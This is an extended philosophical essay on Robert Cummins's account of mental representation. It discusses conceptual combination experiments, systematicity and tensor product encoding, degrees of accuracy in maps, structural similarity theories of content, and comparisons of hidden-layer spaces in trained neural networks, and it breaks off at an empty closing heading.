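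To test their model, Smith and colleagues took its votes from lists of properties written by students. Thirty students listed the properties of 15 fruits, and another 30 listed those of 15 vegetables. A further 30 rated these items as examples of ten concepts, including 'vegetable', 'red vegetable' and 'long fruit'. The average correlation between predicted and actual ratings was about 0.70, and for the four vegetable combinations it was 0.88. For 'long fruit' it was only 0.11, which the researchers attributed to having chosen fruits that mostly varied little in length. They had also adjusted four numbers in the model to fit the ratings, so the correlations somewhat overstate how well it predicts.

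The model assumes that an adjective such as 'brown' or 'wooden' changes one attribute and leaves the others alone. Medin and Shoben (1988), in *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination*, found that this assumption is too strong. People judged small spoons more typical than large ones, but large wooden spoons more typical than small wooden ones, so 'wooden' affects size as well as material. Smith and colleagues suggested that people may simply remember the wooden spoons they have seen. Hampton and Jönsson, in *Typicality and Compositionality*, accommodate such cases by extending the principle of compositionality, so that the content of the whole is determined by general knowledge together with the parts and the way they combine.

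Fodor and Lepore think this addition gives up what compositionality was meant to explain. They also give the example of pet fish who live in Armenia and have recently swallowed their owners. Nobody has any general knowledge of such fish that could interfere, so people should fall back on a prototype built by rule, but they don't seem to have one. Cummins would have less reason to object, because he never expected the words alone to determine what a listener ends up with. He could take the model as a sketch of how knowledge of brown things might alter knowledge of apples, though only in a very simple case where the designers had already sorted the knowledge into attributes and values.

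### Weapons that are also tools

People also depart from Tarski's rule when they judge whether something belongs to a category, not just when they judge how typical it is. In an experiment the psychologist James Hampton published in 1988, people judged whether items belonged to single categories, such as weapons and tools. A week later they judged whether the same items belonged to a combination, such as weapons that are also tools. If they had followed the rule, they would have accepted an item for the combination only if they had accepted it for both categories.

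Chater, Lyon and Myers (1990), in *Why Are Conjunctive Categories Overextended?*, repeated the main parts of the experiment and analysed the answers of eight people, who judged 16 items for each of six pairs of categories. In 15.6 per cent of cases, people accepted an item for the combination after rejecting it for at least one of the single categories, and in 12 of these cases they had rejected it for both. In only 2.9 per cent of cases did they make the opposite mismatch, rejecting an item for the combination after accepting it for both categories. People may forget or change their minds over a week, but Chater and colleagues worked out that this would produce equal numbers of the two mismatches if people were following the rule.

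The pet fish effect, in which an item gets a higher rating for the combination than for either category alone, appeared in only 3 per cent of cases. Word order also affected the ratings, which Tarski's rule does not predict. Being a tool mattered more than being a weapon in 'a weapon that is also a tool', and less in 'a tool that is also a weapon'.

Chater and colleagues still found the tendency when they asked only about membership, and it grew when they combined three categories. They suggest that people become more lenient as the number of requirements increases, because in real life they often have to settle for the best available fit. In a study of disjunctions, Hampton found errors in both directions for 'fruits or vegetables'. People placed some items in one of the two categories but did not count them as 'fruits or vegetables', which could not happen if they applied the usual rule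 for 'or'.

A defender of satisfaction conditions can say that people sometimes misapply phrases they understand, or that they used a looser standard for 'tool' the second time. The judgments also conformed to the rule in more than 80 per cent of Chater and colleagues' cases. The results therefore don't show that English lacks a truth-conditional semantics. They are harder to reconcile with the claim that understanding 'a weapon that is also a tool' consists in knowing its satisfaction condition, because people who appear to understand the phrase don't reliably apply it as that condition requires.

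### Sentences as recipes

Cummins thinks the rule would leave most of understanding unexplained even if it were psychologically real. Suppose someone says to you, 'The man holding the brown shoe is my brother', and your mind translates this into Mentalese. You now have |brown| and |shoe|, and each cues what you know about its subject. You can also form |brown shoe| by rule. But this doesn't give you the concept BROWN SHOE, or a conception of the scene with the man in it. So a defender of Mentalese who accepts that terms cue knowledge also has to explain how the mind combines that knowledge.

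Cummins proposes that a listener uses a sentence like a recipe, to work out which pieces of knowledge to assemble and roughly how. The resulting thought need not resemble the sentence any more than a cake resembles its recipe. His simplest case is a model village that a person builds by following instructions about bins and squares. He thinks the idea also explains how people can communicate things that their words can't express. For example, someone who says 'the scar looked like this' and then draws it uses 'this' to make a place for the drawing, which isn't language. According to Cummins, every word works this way once it reaches the listener's head.

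He takes the knowledge to be know-how. Someone who has the concept of a shoe can recognise a shoe, knows how people wear shoes and, if she can speak, can describe one. She doesn't need a stored description to do this, and people describe the same thing differently on different occasions. To understand 'brown shoe', a listener would have to build a temporary mental structure out of her know-how about brown and about shoes. An ordinary learned association between the two wouldn't work, since she would have to learn it first and then unlearn it. Hearing about yellow dogs early in a conversation makes it easier to understand talk of brown dogs later, whereas a fresh association between dogs and yellow ought to make it harder.

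Cummins admits that "we are nowhere near to understanding how this might be done". The model village doesn't help much, because its houses and trees are already finished and the builder only has to put them side by side. In 'brown shoe', knowledge about one concept has to change knowledge about the other. The 1988 model of brown apples describes such a change, but nothing in it would extend to a man holding a shoe.

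### Pietroski's instructions

Pietroski, in *Concepts, Meanings and Truth*, also treats meanings as instructions, but he is more specific about what they build. On his view, the meaning of 'brown cow' is an instruction to fetch a concept from the place in memory linked to 'brown', fetch another from the place linked to 'cow', and conjoin them. Likewise, the meaning of 'kick a brown cow' is an instruction to build a concept that applies to something if it is a kick and its target is a brown cow. To make such combinations possible, a child who learns a word uses the concepts she already has to introduce a new one of the right form. Her older concept of kicking may relate a kicker to what he kicks, but the new one just classifies events as kicks.

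Pietroski compares a word such as 'book' to an instruction to fetch a rabbit from a room full of rabbits. The word can lead to a concept of bound volumes or to a concept of their contents, just as one can carry out the instruction by fetching any of the rabbits. An instruction isn't true of anything, and it makes no sense to ask whether the instruction itself is male or female.

Pietroski also doubts that the concepts a person builds by following these instructions have satisfaction conditions. Suppose a school and a church face each other. 'The school faces the church' would call for a concept of an event in which only the school does the facing, and 'The church faces the school' for one in which only the church does. If these concepts had satisfaction conditions, the world would have to contain two separate facings, and it is hard to believe that we can learn this from grammar. He concludes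 that the built concepts are useful starting points, which people have to refine with other mental resources to form a thought that is true or false.

Pietroski's proposal separates combining by rule from having satisfaction conditions, two ideas that Fodor and Cummins both tend to treat as one. The rule for 'brown cow' has the same form as Tarski's clause for conjunction, but it operates on symbols that may not be true of any cows. Concepts could therefore combine by rule without having satisfaction conditions, so Cummins could accept that thought is productive while rejecting Davidson's Conjecture. But Pietroski, like Fodor, takes concepts to be mental symbols, and conjoining two symbols doesn't merge what a person knows about brown things with what she knows about cows, so that part of the problem remains as Cummins left it.

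### Mary loves John

Fodor also argues for a language of thought from a feature of thought he calls systematicity. Anyone who can understand 'Mary loves John' can also understand 'John loves Mary'. According to the explanation Yates gives in his review of *The World in the Head*, understanding a sentence means thinking a thought with the same content. The thought that Mary loves John has the same basic parts as the thought that John loves Mary, and the mind has processes that can rearrange those parts. A person who can form one thought can therefore form the other.

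Cummins's reply, that a network can process such structure without language-like symbols, relies on a method that Paul Smolensky published in 1990, known as tensor product encoding. A small example shows how it works. Let two numbers stand for each person and two for each role:

- Mary = (3, 1) and John = (1, 2)
- lover = (1, 1) and loved = (1, −1)

To bind a person to a role, we multiply each of the person's numbers by each of the role's numbers, which gives four products. Mary as lover is (3, 3, 1, 1), and John as loved is (1, −1, 2, −2). Adding these position by position gives (4, 2, 3, −1), which encodes 'Mary loves John'. The same steps give (4, −2, 3, 1) for 'John loves Mary'. (A fuller version would also have a role for the verb.)

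Each number in (4, 2, 3, −1) is the sum of a contribution from Mary and one from John, but we can still recover the vector for each. To find the lover, we multiply the first pair of numbers by (1, 1) and add the products, which gives 4 + 2 = 6, and do the same to the second pair, which gives 3 − 1 = 2. Halving the results gives (3, 1), which is Mary. If we use (1, −1) instead, we get (1, 2), which is John.

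Fodor's standard objection is that human thought is systematic by a law of nature, but a network that uses tensor products is systematic only if someone trains it on a suitable range of sentences. Someone could also build a network that could process only one of the two sentences about Mary and John, so the encoding doesn't explain why people always understand both.

Cummins and his co-authors gave two replies. The first is that people handle other things systematically besides sentences. Someone who can imagine a cup on a book can presumably imagine a book on a cup, although mental images don't have the structure of sentences. If every kind of systematicity required an inner code of matching structure, the mind would need a different code for each. The second is that a system must be sensitive to a domain's structure to treat it systematically, but it can be sensitive to that structure if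 its encoding preserves it, even if the encoding doesn't share it. Tensor products preserve structure in this way, since we could recover Mary and John from the four numbers.

Yates thinks the second reply leads to a dilemma. If the network responds to the recovered structure, it stores sentences in an unusual form and unpacks them before use, so it has a language of thought after all. If it doesn't, as Smolensky maintained, the structure has no causal role and can't explain why people who understand one sentence also understand the other. Yates adds that if recovery is allowed, Fodor can use it too, since a language of thought could encode the structure of images.

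The four-number example suggests that the dilemma is weaker than it looks. Changing the signs of the second and fourth numbers turns 'Mary loves John' into 'John loves Mary', and the same operation works for any two people. The system responds to the structure of the sentence in one step, without ever recovering Mary or John. Fodor could fairly reply that this works only because the roles have convenient values and someone chose the right operation. But a language of thought needs a similar assumption. A Mentalese whose grammar allowed |Mary| before |loves| but never after it would also be unsystematic, so having words and grammar doesn't guarantee systematicity either.

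### Networks that learn to combine

Experiments can partly answer whether training alone can make a network systematic. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2023), in *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-Learning Neural Network*, gave people and a network a few examples from an invented language, then tested them on new combinations of its words. For instance, if 'dax' stands for a red circle and 'fep' after a word means three of what that word stands for, 'dax fep' means three red circles. After training on many other invented languages, in which the words had different meanings, the network did about as well as the people, who were right roughly four times in five. It still failed tests that required longer outputs than those in its training.

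Researchers disagree about how much this shows. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argues that such networks succeed only under a narrow form of training and haven't acquired human-like systematicity. But in *Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found that standard networks learned to handle new combinations of familiar parts when the networks and their training data were large enough and the training covered enough of the possible combinations. When a network succeeded, the researchers could recover the parts of the task from its internal activity by a linear calculation, much as we recovered Mary from the four numbers.

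The second result fits the claim of Cummins and his co-authors that systematic behaviour depends on an encoding that preserves structure. It doesn't meet Fodor's demand for a law, because the networks were systematic only after suitable training, but it makes that demand look less pressing. People also learn language from a wide range of sentences, and a child who hears 'Mary loves John' will hear many other names on both sides of the verb. If ordinary experience is nearly always broad enough, people could be reliably systematic without a language of thought that guarantees it. However, these experiments concern how a system arranges parts it can already represent, so they don't show how knowledge of brown things and knowledge of shoes become knowledge of a brown shoe.

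## Accuracy in degrees as an alternative to truth

If a body of knowledge isn't true of things the way a word is, Cummins needs another account of how it can cause error. He had already worked out much of one in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (Cummins, 1996), where he started with error and hoped that a theory of error would constrain a theory of representation. Causal theorists had started with content and then tried to make room for error, which led them into the disjunction problem.

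### The chess machine

His main example is a machine playing a chess endgame. It represents a position as a grid with one entry for each of the 64 squares. In the grid for the starting position, P1, four entries name a piece and the other 60 are zero. One part of the program looks ahead by predicting a move by the opponent's king, considering a reply with the machine's king, and predicting another move by the opponent's king. To judge the reply, it needs a grid for the resulting position, P2, but it builds one for a different position, P3. P3 is a stalemate, a draw in which the player to move isn't in check but has no legal move, so the machine rejects the reply.

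Cummins calls P2 the target of the grid and P3 its content. The machine errs because the two differ. The grid itself represents P3 perfectly and would be correct if the machine needed P3.

The program's design determines the target. The program has a place to store the position after the moves, and the rest of the program uses whatever is stored there as that position. Cummins doesn't define the target as whatever the machine would have to represent to succeed, because a machine can succeed through a mistake. It might misrepresent the consequences of a move, wrongly reject the move, and do well as a result.

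The same representation can be an error in one use and not in another. When Pavlov's dog hears the bell, a |food| occurs in its head. This is an error if the mechanism that produces |food| has the function of representing the sound the dog is hearing, but not if its function is to represent what is about to come.

Error in this sense differs from falsehood. Cummins imagines a student who learns that people recognise letters more easily in words than alone, and that this also holds for pronounceable made-up words. The student remembers only the first part, so when a multiple-choice test asks for the best description of the effect, he picks a sentence that is true but is the wrong answer. Conversely, someone who supposes a falsehood in order to refute it makes no error if it is the falsehood she meant to suppose.

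The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* borrows the word "target" to draw the same distinction. When someone mistakes a crumpled newspaper blowing down the street for a cat, the newspaper is the target, but her representation has a different content.

But targets don't replace satisfaction conditions. In 1996 Cummins still defined the grid's content as whatever its satisfaction condition specifies, and he defined error as the target's failure to satisfy the content. When the man took a gelding for a cow, his target was the animal in the stall, which didn't satisfy |cow|. A defender of satisfaction conditions can accept all of this, and has good reason to, because a satisfaction condition doesn't by itself determine which thing is supposed to meet it.

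The grid even suits rules like Tarski's. A position satisfies an entry if and only if the square holds what the entry lists for it, and it satisfies the grid if and only if it satisfies all 64 entries.

### What Cummins gave up

In "Truth and Meaning", Cummins reports that he used to think pictures could express propositions. He followed Robert Stalnaker in taking a proposition to be a set of possible worlds, so a picture could express the set of worlds it fits. By 2002 he had come to agree with John Haugeland that propositions are the kind of content suited to sentences, and that pictures and maps have contents of another kind.

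This was less of a reversal than it sounds, because the 1996 book already says that most representations don't have propositions as their contents. The grid, for instance, represents a position, which isn't true or false. The larger difference is that a target either satisfies a content or it doesn't, whereas in 2002 Cummins held that maps, pictures and graphs are accurate to varying degrees.

Pictures and maps can also be more or less accurate in several respects at once. A picture can show size, shape, colour and location. One picture may do better on size and shape while another does better on colour and location, without either being more accurate overall. Greater accuracy in one respect often has drawbacks. The centre of the eye picks up more detail and colour but is less sensitive to dim light. A one-page map of every street in London would be either too big to use in a car or too small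 to read without a magnifying glass. Cummins concludes that such representations fit possible worlds to varying degrees in several respects, rather than dividing them neatly into those that fit and those that don't.

These representations work by structural similarity: relations among their parts match relations among the things they represent. The spacing of dots on a map, for example, matches the distances between towns. So, unlike an arbitrary symbol such as |cow|, a map lets a person measure how far apart two towns are. Artiga (2024), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, identifies the comparison with maps as a key motivation for such theories. Everyone agrees that maps represent, so if a mind uses an inner mechanism as a traveller uses a map, there is good reason to say that the mechanism represents too.

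### Two maps of three towns

Suppose Barton is 8 km due east of Ashby, and Colby is 6 km due north of Ashby. Two people each sketch a map of the area with a scale and an arrow pointing north.

| Journey | Actual | Map 1 | Map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby to Barton | 8 km, due east | 8.4 km, 20° south of east | 10 km, 4° south of east |
| Ashby to Colby | 6 km, due north | 6.3 km, 20° east of north | 7.5 km, 4° east of north |
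| Barton to Colby | 10 km, 53° west of north | 10.5 km, 33° west of north | 12.5 km, 49° west of north |

On Map 1 every distance is 5 per cent too long and every direction is 20° out. On Map 2 every distance is 25 per cent too long, but the directions are only 4° out. A driver who follows straight, signposted roads around the three towns will cover 24 km. The distance is 25.2 km on Map 1 and 30 km on Map 2, so Map 1 is better for working out how much fuel she needs. A walker going from Ashby to Barton by compass in fog will pass within about 0.6 km of Barton if he uses Map 2, but will miss it by about 2.7 km if he uses Map 1.

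To say which map is more accurate overall, we need to combine the two kinds of error into one score. One way is to multiply the error in degrees by a weight and add the percentage error in distance. If the weight is 1, Map 1 scores 5 + 20 = 25 and Map 2 scores 25 + 4 = 29, so Map 1 is more accurate. If the weight is 2, Map 1 scores 5 + 40 = 45 and Map 2 scores 25 + 8 = 33, so Map 2 is more accurate. The maps tie at a weight of 1.25.

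A critic can object that accuracy conditions are satisfaction conditions under another name. If the weight stays at 1 and a map counts as accurate when it scores 27 or less, then each map has a set of possible arrangements of the towns for which it would be accurate. The actual arrangement belongs to Map 1's set but not to Map 2's. Belonging to a map's set looks like a condition that the towns must meet for the map to be true of them.

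Cummins can reply that neither the weight nor the threshold is on the map. With a threshold of 30 both maps pass, and with a threshold of 20 neither does. If the weight is 2 and the threshold is 40, only Map 2 passes. The driver and the walker have reasons to choose differently, but the maps and the towns are the same for both. Also, if we know only that both maps pass, we can't explain why the walker gets closer to Barton with Map 2, but we can explain it from the 4° and the 20°.

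The critic could answer that sentences also depend on context. "Barton is 8 km from Ashby" is true enough for most purposes if the distance is really 8.1 km. Cummins acknowledges that vague language raises problems that look similar, but says it isn't clear that they are related. Maps differ from the simplest vague words in having several dimensions, so they need a weight as well as a threshold. Some comparisons need no weight, though, since a third map with distances 30 per cent too long and directions 25° out would be worse than both of the others however we weighed the errors.

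A better version of the objection needs neither a weight nor a threshold. To say that Map 1 makes a journey 5 per cent too long, we must already know that it shows Barton as 8.4 km from Ashby. So Map 1 would be exactly right for some arrangement of the towns, and its errors measure how far the actual arrangement is from that one. Being arranged in that way is a satisfaction condition. This version seems to me to succeed against any claim that accuracy needs no satisfaction conditions at all.

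Cummins can still say that the exact condition explains little, because the towns don't meet it for either map, yet both maps are useful for different things. That is a good reason to care about degrees of accuracy, but it applies to sentences too. "Barton is 8.4 km from Ashby" is also false and close enough to be useful. Measuring accuracy in degrees doesn't always help, either. A chess grid with one piece on the wrong square may be right about 62 of 64 squares and still cause the machine to classify a winning position as a stalemate.

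### Truth conditions for maps

Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi published a formal semantics for maps in 1999, three years before Cummins wrote that "no one would dream" of using Tarski's methods to explain how maps and pictures represent. The basic idea is that a map that marks woodland in green is true if and only if every place that corresponds to a green region is wooded and every place that corresponds to an unmarked region isn't. The map's truth condition follows from the colours of its regions and the rule that matches regions with places, much as the condition for 'brown horse' follows from the conditions for its words.

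Michael Rescorla argued in 2009 that colouring a region is unlike applying a predicate to a name. The sentence "Ashby is wooded" leaves open whether Barton is wooded too. But if a map shows woodland in green and only Ashby is green, the map also represents Barton as not wooded. Rescorla's claim was that maps have a geometric structure rather than a logical one, not that they can't be correct or incorrect. He used models of robot navigation to show that a system could still reason with them.

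Elisabeth Camp also emphasises that maps combine their parts by spatial arrangement. Someone can write that Ashby is 8 km from Barton and 6 km from Colby without saying how far Barton is from Colby, which could be anything from 2 to 14 km. If she maps the three towns to scale, she has to put Barton and Colby a definite distance apart.

Cummins therefore seems to be wrong that truth-conditional semantics can't apply to maps, but right that we can't simply treat them as sentences. Casati and Varzi's approach works best for features that a place either has or lacks. For the positions of dots, we again have to choose between requiring an exact match, which no sketch map achieves, and setting a tolerance. A semantics for maps also presupposes a rule that matches points on the paper with places on the ground. Mapmakers supply that rule by convention, but if there are maps in the head, something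 else has to supply it.

### Why similarity is not enough

Structural similarity can't supply the rule by itself, because it is too common. If three crumbs fall on a table and the gaps between them are unequal, there is exactly one way to match them with Ashby, Barton and Colby so that the closest two crumbs match the closest two towns and the farthest two match the farthest two. The crumbs share this structure with the towns, but nobody would call them a map of the towns.

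We could require more, for instance that the gaps have the same proportions as the distances. But if we may choose any relation we like, we can match almost anything with anything. If four monkeys ranked by dominance are paired in any way with four nerve cells, some relation will hold from one cell to another exactly when the first cell's monkey dominates the second's, even if we can only describe that relation by listing the pairs of cells. Shea's example is that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London correspond, under some matching, to the settlements, rivers and mountains of India. The Survey of India was an achievement because it produced a correspondence that people could use.

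Millikan (2021), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, says that Cummins accepts part of this consequence. On his 1996 view, a representation equally represents everything that shares its structure. The target determines which of them is relevant in a given use. A map of Chicago may share its structure with many other things, but when someone uses it to get around Chicago, only whether it matches Chicago matters.

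Millikan replies that a target isn't enough, because whether a representation matches its target depends on how we read it. Maps 1 and 2, for example, each show a triangle of exactly the right shape, only turned and enlarged. Someone who took the arrow on Map 1 to point 20° away from north, and adjusted the scale by 5 per cent, would find no mistake in it. The same treatment would make Map 2 accurate too. So the errors in the table are errors only under a given rule for reading the arrow and the scale.

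The objection also applies to the chess machine. Millikan points out that, on a suitable reading, its grid could represent any chess position. On some reading, then, the grid for P3 correctly represents P2, and the machine made no error. Replying that the machine doesn't read its grids that way would appeal to how it uses them, and Cummins wanted content to be independent of use. According to Millikan, he even allows that a representation can be correct when it is upside down for the system that has to use it and causes that system to break down.

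Her own solution is that a representation's content depends on the rule that evolution or learning designed its user to follow in reading it. She adds that such a rule usually covers a whole system of representations. If a honeybee's dance rotates by 20°, the nectar direction it represents also rotates by 20°. The relevant structure lies in the relations between possible dances, and a single dance needs very little structure of its own.

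Cummins sometimes writes of a "representational scheme", and Millikan thinks that his claims make sense only if he assumes one. If he does, it is harder for him to deny that sentences also represent partly by their structure, because the difference between "John loves Jane" and "Jane loves John" systematically matches a difference between two situations. Cummins holds that sentences have their meanings by convention and that any structural similarity is irrelevant to those meanings.

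### Content that its owner can't yet use

Cummins kept use out of content because he thought a representation can have content that the system containing it can't currently exploit. In *Representation and unexploited content* (2006), he and several colleagues argue that any theory of content fit to support cognitive science must allow for this. They reject accounts based on biological function because, they argue, these accounts derive content from what representations are for and so can't allow for unexploited content.

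A driverless car that Cummins described in 1996 illustrates the idea. A card with a winding slit runs through the car. As the car moves, cogs on its rear axle pull the card along, and a pin in the slit turns the front wheels left or right. The car will get through any track whose bends match the slit, if it starts in the right place. The slit also has the same number of left-hand bends as the track, but the car doesn't use this number. Suppose an engineer adds a device that runs the card through in advance, counts the left-hand bends and displays the total. She hasn't altered the card, so it seems natural to say that the device reads off something the card already represented. If content came only from use, the card would have acquired this content when she fitted the device, and the content couldn't explain why fitting the device was worthwhile.

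Something similar seems to happen when people learn. A woman who has used a mental map of her town only to get to work may later realise that she can use it to find a short cut. It would be odd to say that the map began to represent the distance between two streets only when she thought of going from one to the other. Cummins and his colleagues suspect that philosophers have missed such cases because they tend to think of representation as reference, or fail to distinguish it from indication. This is plausible, since a name or a warning light has little internal structure in which to discover anything new.

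A defender of use-based theories can reply that the card carried information someone could have used, but that this isn't yet content. The shapes of the slit and the track are enough to explain why the counting device works. The disagreement is then partly about the word 'content', but not entirely, because content is supposed to make error possible. Suppose the slit has one extra kink, too slight to affect the steering. On Cummins's account, whether the card was wrong about the number of bends before anyone counted them depends on its target, which depends on what the card is for. The card was wrong if it is for representing the whole track, but not if it is only for steering. So even Cummins has to appeal to function to decide whether unexploited content is in error.

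### Shea's requirement that the system use the match

Shea takes structural similarity seriously as a source of content but denies that it can provide content on its own. His main example is the rat's hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation. It contains place cells, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots tend to activate one another. While the rat rests, its place cells sometimes fire in sequences that match routes, including one it is about to take to food. For simplicity, Shea assumes that the rat runs through several sequences that end at the food and follows the one that takes the least time.

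If this is right, the rat uses the links between its cells as a stand-in for distances. Shea sets conditions for the links to represent nearness. Later processing in the brain must respond to the links in a systematic way. The relation the links correspond to must matter to the rat's tasks, as nearness does and the brightness of the floor presumably doesn't. And the correspondence must help explain how the rat came to perform those tasks reliably. The crumbs and the pebbles fail these conditions, since nothing uses the relations between them.

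Shea contrasts the rat with vervet monkeys, which have one alarm call for eagles, another for leopards and a third for snakes. Eagles are usually higher up than leopards, and leopards higher up than snakes, so we can order the calls by the usual heights of the predators. But a monkey responds to each call separately and makes no use of their order, so the calls don't represent relative height. Cummins could object that we made up this order, whereas the bends in the slit are really there. But suppose the call for eagles happened to be the longest and the call for snakes the shortest. The order would then be as real as the bends, and we still wouldn't be tempted to say that the calls represent height.

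One possible compromise is that use determines how to read a representation, and the structure then provides more content than anyone has used so far. The car already uses distance along the card for distance along the track, and the sideways position of the slit for steering. Given that way of reading the card, the number of left-hand bends follows whether or not anyone counts them. The monkeys have no comparable way of reading the order of their calls. Shea accepts something close to this compromise for the rat, saying that a new place cell that had never responded to any location could still represent one because of its links to other cells. The compromise would give Cummins a good deal of unexploited content and answer Millikan's question about the chess grid, but Cummins would have to give up the claim that content is independent of use.

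Shea's theory allows for degrees of accuracy. The links between place cells need to match distances only approximately to explain why the rat takes a route close to the shortest one. Several slightly different scales for converting firing times into distances may explain its behaviour equally well, and if so, there is no fact about which scale gives the exact content. One can therefore accept Cummins's account of accuracy without accepting his view that structure alone provides content.

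In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a commentary on Shea's book of the same name, Rupert (2021) objects to a different part of the theory. For Shea, representations explain successful behaviour, and a creature has none until some of its behaviour has become established through success. Rupert thinks this misdescribes cognitive science. Psychologists try to explain patterns in behaviour that we wouldn't expect by chance, whether or not they regard the patterns as successes. For example, people who have seen the word 'stamp' too briefly to notice it are more likely to write 'lamp' when they list pieces of furniture. Some people refuse to eat fudge in the shape of faeces although they know that it is fudge. Others have the delusion that they are dead. Explanations of these cases are likely to mention representations, but it is hard to say what would count as success in any of them.

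Rupert considers the reply that success is relative to a person's goals, but answers that goals already have content, so they can't help explain where content comes from. He adds that biological needs such as food and shelter have no clear connection to the doodles on a notebook. Shea might instead appeal to the precise functions that parts of the brain compute, since each function would have its own correct results. Rupert doubts that much of the brain is so orderly. He proposes treating possible sources of content as variables in a statistical model. For example, we could ask how much the past correlation between Pat's presence and the activity of some unit in a person's brain explains differences in how likely that person is to greet Pat.

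This criticism gives little support to Cummins, since Rupert still looks for content in whatever helps to explain behaviour, and he allows that much of Shea's framework could survive without the emphasis on success. For example, a woman with a delusion about a street may take a long detour to avoid it. Her knowledge of the street layout explains her route because it matches the streets well enough, whether or not the detour counts as a success.

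## Reading the states of trained networks as concepts

Cummins thought neural networks showed how a mind could store a body of knowledge without storing sentences. In a simple network, an input such as a photograph sets the activity of the first layer of units. The activity spreads through connections of different strengths, called weights, to a hidden layer and then to the output. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are mostly right. After training, the activity changes with every input but the weights stay the same.

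Cummins takes concepts to be know-how, and he thinks a network's weights capture know-how naturally. His examples include a network by James McClelland and David Rumelhart that knows how to retrieve an item from memory when given a cue, and NETtalk, by Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg, which knows how to pronounce English text. Following John Haugeland, he expects that nobody will ever fully translate a set of weights into sentences, just as nobody can fully translate a picture into words.

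If a concept is know-how in the weights, it is hard to isolate. A network that recognises faces, for example, uses the same weights for every face. The activity in the hidden layer is easier to study. Cummins borrows a simplified example from the philosopher Paul Churchland, in which a network learns to sort photographs of faces into four families. With three hidden units, each photograph produces three numbers, which we can treat as a point in three-dimensional space. After training, the points for each family cluster around a centre, which Churchland calls a prototype point. Cummins finds it reasonable to think of prototype points as something like individual concepts. In a real network built by Garrison Cottrell, points for female faces tended to lie closer to one another than to points for male faces. For networks that process a sequence of inputs, such as Jeffrey Elman's grammar network,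 Cummins thinks a path through the space is a better candidate for a concept than a point.

These regions come closer to having satisfaction conditions than Cummins's comparison with books suggests. If the network puts a photograph of someone from one family in another family's region, it has misclassified the photograph, so we could say that belonging to the family is the condition for that region. But this counts as a mistake because the trainer paired the photograph with a different family name. If the members of a family also share a long chin, the points would cluster in the same way whether the region was for the family or for long chins. So both the region's topic and its satisfaction condition are unclear until we consider what the training was for.

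### Comparing networks that differ inside

Fodor and Lepore challenged Churchland in 1992 to say when two people have the same conceptual space. If a concept is a position in a space, your concept can match mine only if our spaces have the same dimensions. In a network each hidden unit is a dimension, so it seems impossible to compare a network with three hidden units to one with ten. Laakso and Cottrell answered in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998) that we can ignore the dimensions and compare the distances between points within each space.

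Suppose a network with two hidden units places a red sample at (0, 0), a yellow one at (3, 0) and a blue one at (0, 4). A network with three hidden units places the same samples at (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 7) and (1, 9, 1). The distances from red to yellow, red to blue and yellow to blue are 3, 4 and 5 in the first network and 6, 8 and 10 in the second. The second set of distances is double the first, so the correlation between them is 1.

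Laakso and Cottrell used instrument readings of the light from 627 colour samples, each labelled red, yellow, green, blue or purple. They coded the samples in four ways, which they compared to the senses of different species. The "real" code gave the intensity of the light at 12 wavelengths as numbers between 0 and 1. The "binary" code wrote each intensity as eight ones and zeros, and the "Gaussian" code spread each intensity over five input units. The "sequential" code replaced the readings with a number for each sample, from 001 to 627. These numbers still carried some information because the samples were listed in colour order, with all the reds first.

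For each code they trained five networks with three hidden units and different random starting weights. They measured the distance between every pair of samples in each network's hidden layer, 196,251 distances per network, and correlated these distances between networks. In a second experiment they used only the real code, now with all 61 wavelengths in the data, and a version of the sequential code. They varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10, and networks with one or two failed to learn the task.

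| Networks compared | Correlation between hidden-layer distances |
|---|---|
| Same code, different starting weights | Above 0.87 |
| Two different codes out of real, binary and Gaussian | Above 0.8 |
| Sequential code and any other | Somewhat lower |
| Second experiment: same code, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.934 on average |
| Second experiment: real and sequential codes | About 0.3 |

In the second experiment, distances between hidden-layer activations had an average correlation of only 0.232 with distances between inputs for the real code and 0.333 for the sequential code, so the hidden layers were not simply copying the inputs. The results therefore meet the challenge well for networks of different sizes.

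They are less convincing for networks with different "senses". The real and Gaussian inputs already correlated at nearly 1 with each other, and the binary inputs correlated at about 0.6 with both. Only the sequential code differed greatly from the rest, and the correlation with it fell to about 0.3 in the second experiment. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this mainly to the shorter training. Some of the agreement in both experiments also follows from the task, because any network that sorts colours correctly has to keep reds apart from blues.

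Churchland called their work a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore, who replied in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999) that he had confused two kinds of space. In a neural space, each dimension is a neuron and a position is a pattern of activity. In a semantic space, each dimension is a property, such as being hard or animate, and a position reflects what someone believes about a thing. So a method for matching brain states between brains of different sizes does not by itself match their contents. Suppose you and I agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but you also think that rocks are more animate than turtles and as abstract as numbers. Our concepts of a rock match on every dimension that we share, but they hardly seem similar.

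The distinction between the two spaces seems right. But the rock example targets Churchland's idea of fitting a smaller space inside a larger one, and it works less well against Laakso and Cottrell's measure. Someone who thinks that rocks are animate and abstract presumably places them nearer to animals and numbers than I do, so the correlation between our distances would fall. Still, the measure sets no threshold below which our concepts would stop being similar. Calvo Garzón (2003) argues in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* that Churchland's supporters can't use these simulations to deal with people whose histories gave them different background beliefs. The simulations certainly don't include such people, since all the networks learned from the same samples with the same labels.

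Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similarity of content would be much use even if we had it. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but 'Nixon is dead' is not true if Nixon is in a coma. Cummins could accept this, because he doesn't expect concepts to provide truth conditions. A second argument is harder for him to answer, because he wants concepts to explain behaviour. A landscape with a tiger in it may be very similar to the same landscape without one, and much of the point of having a mind is to respond differently to the two. A correlation over 196,251 distances could be very high even if it didn't reflect the one difference that mattered.

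The method uses labels as well as distances. Laakso and Cottrell labelled each point with the sample that produced it, so they knew which distances to compare between the two networks. The points concern colours because colour samples caused them, not because of how far apart they are. A causal theorist would use this connection to give the points satisfaction conditions, and someone who thinks knowledge is about its source could use it to give them a topic.

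### Whether larger models converge

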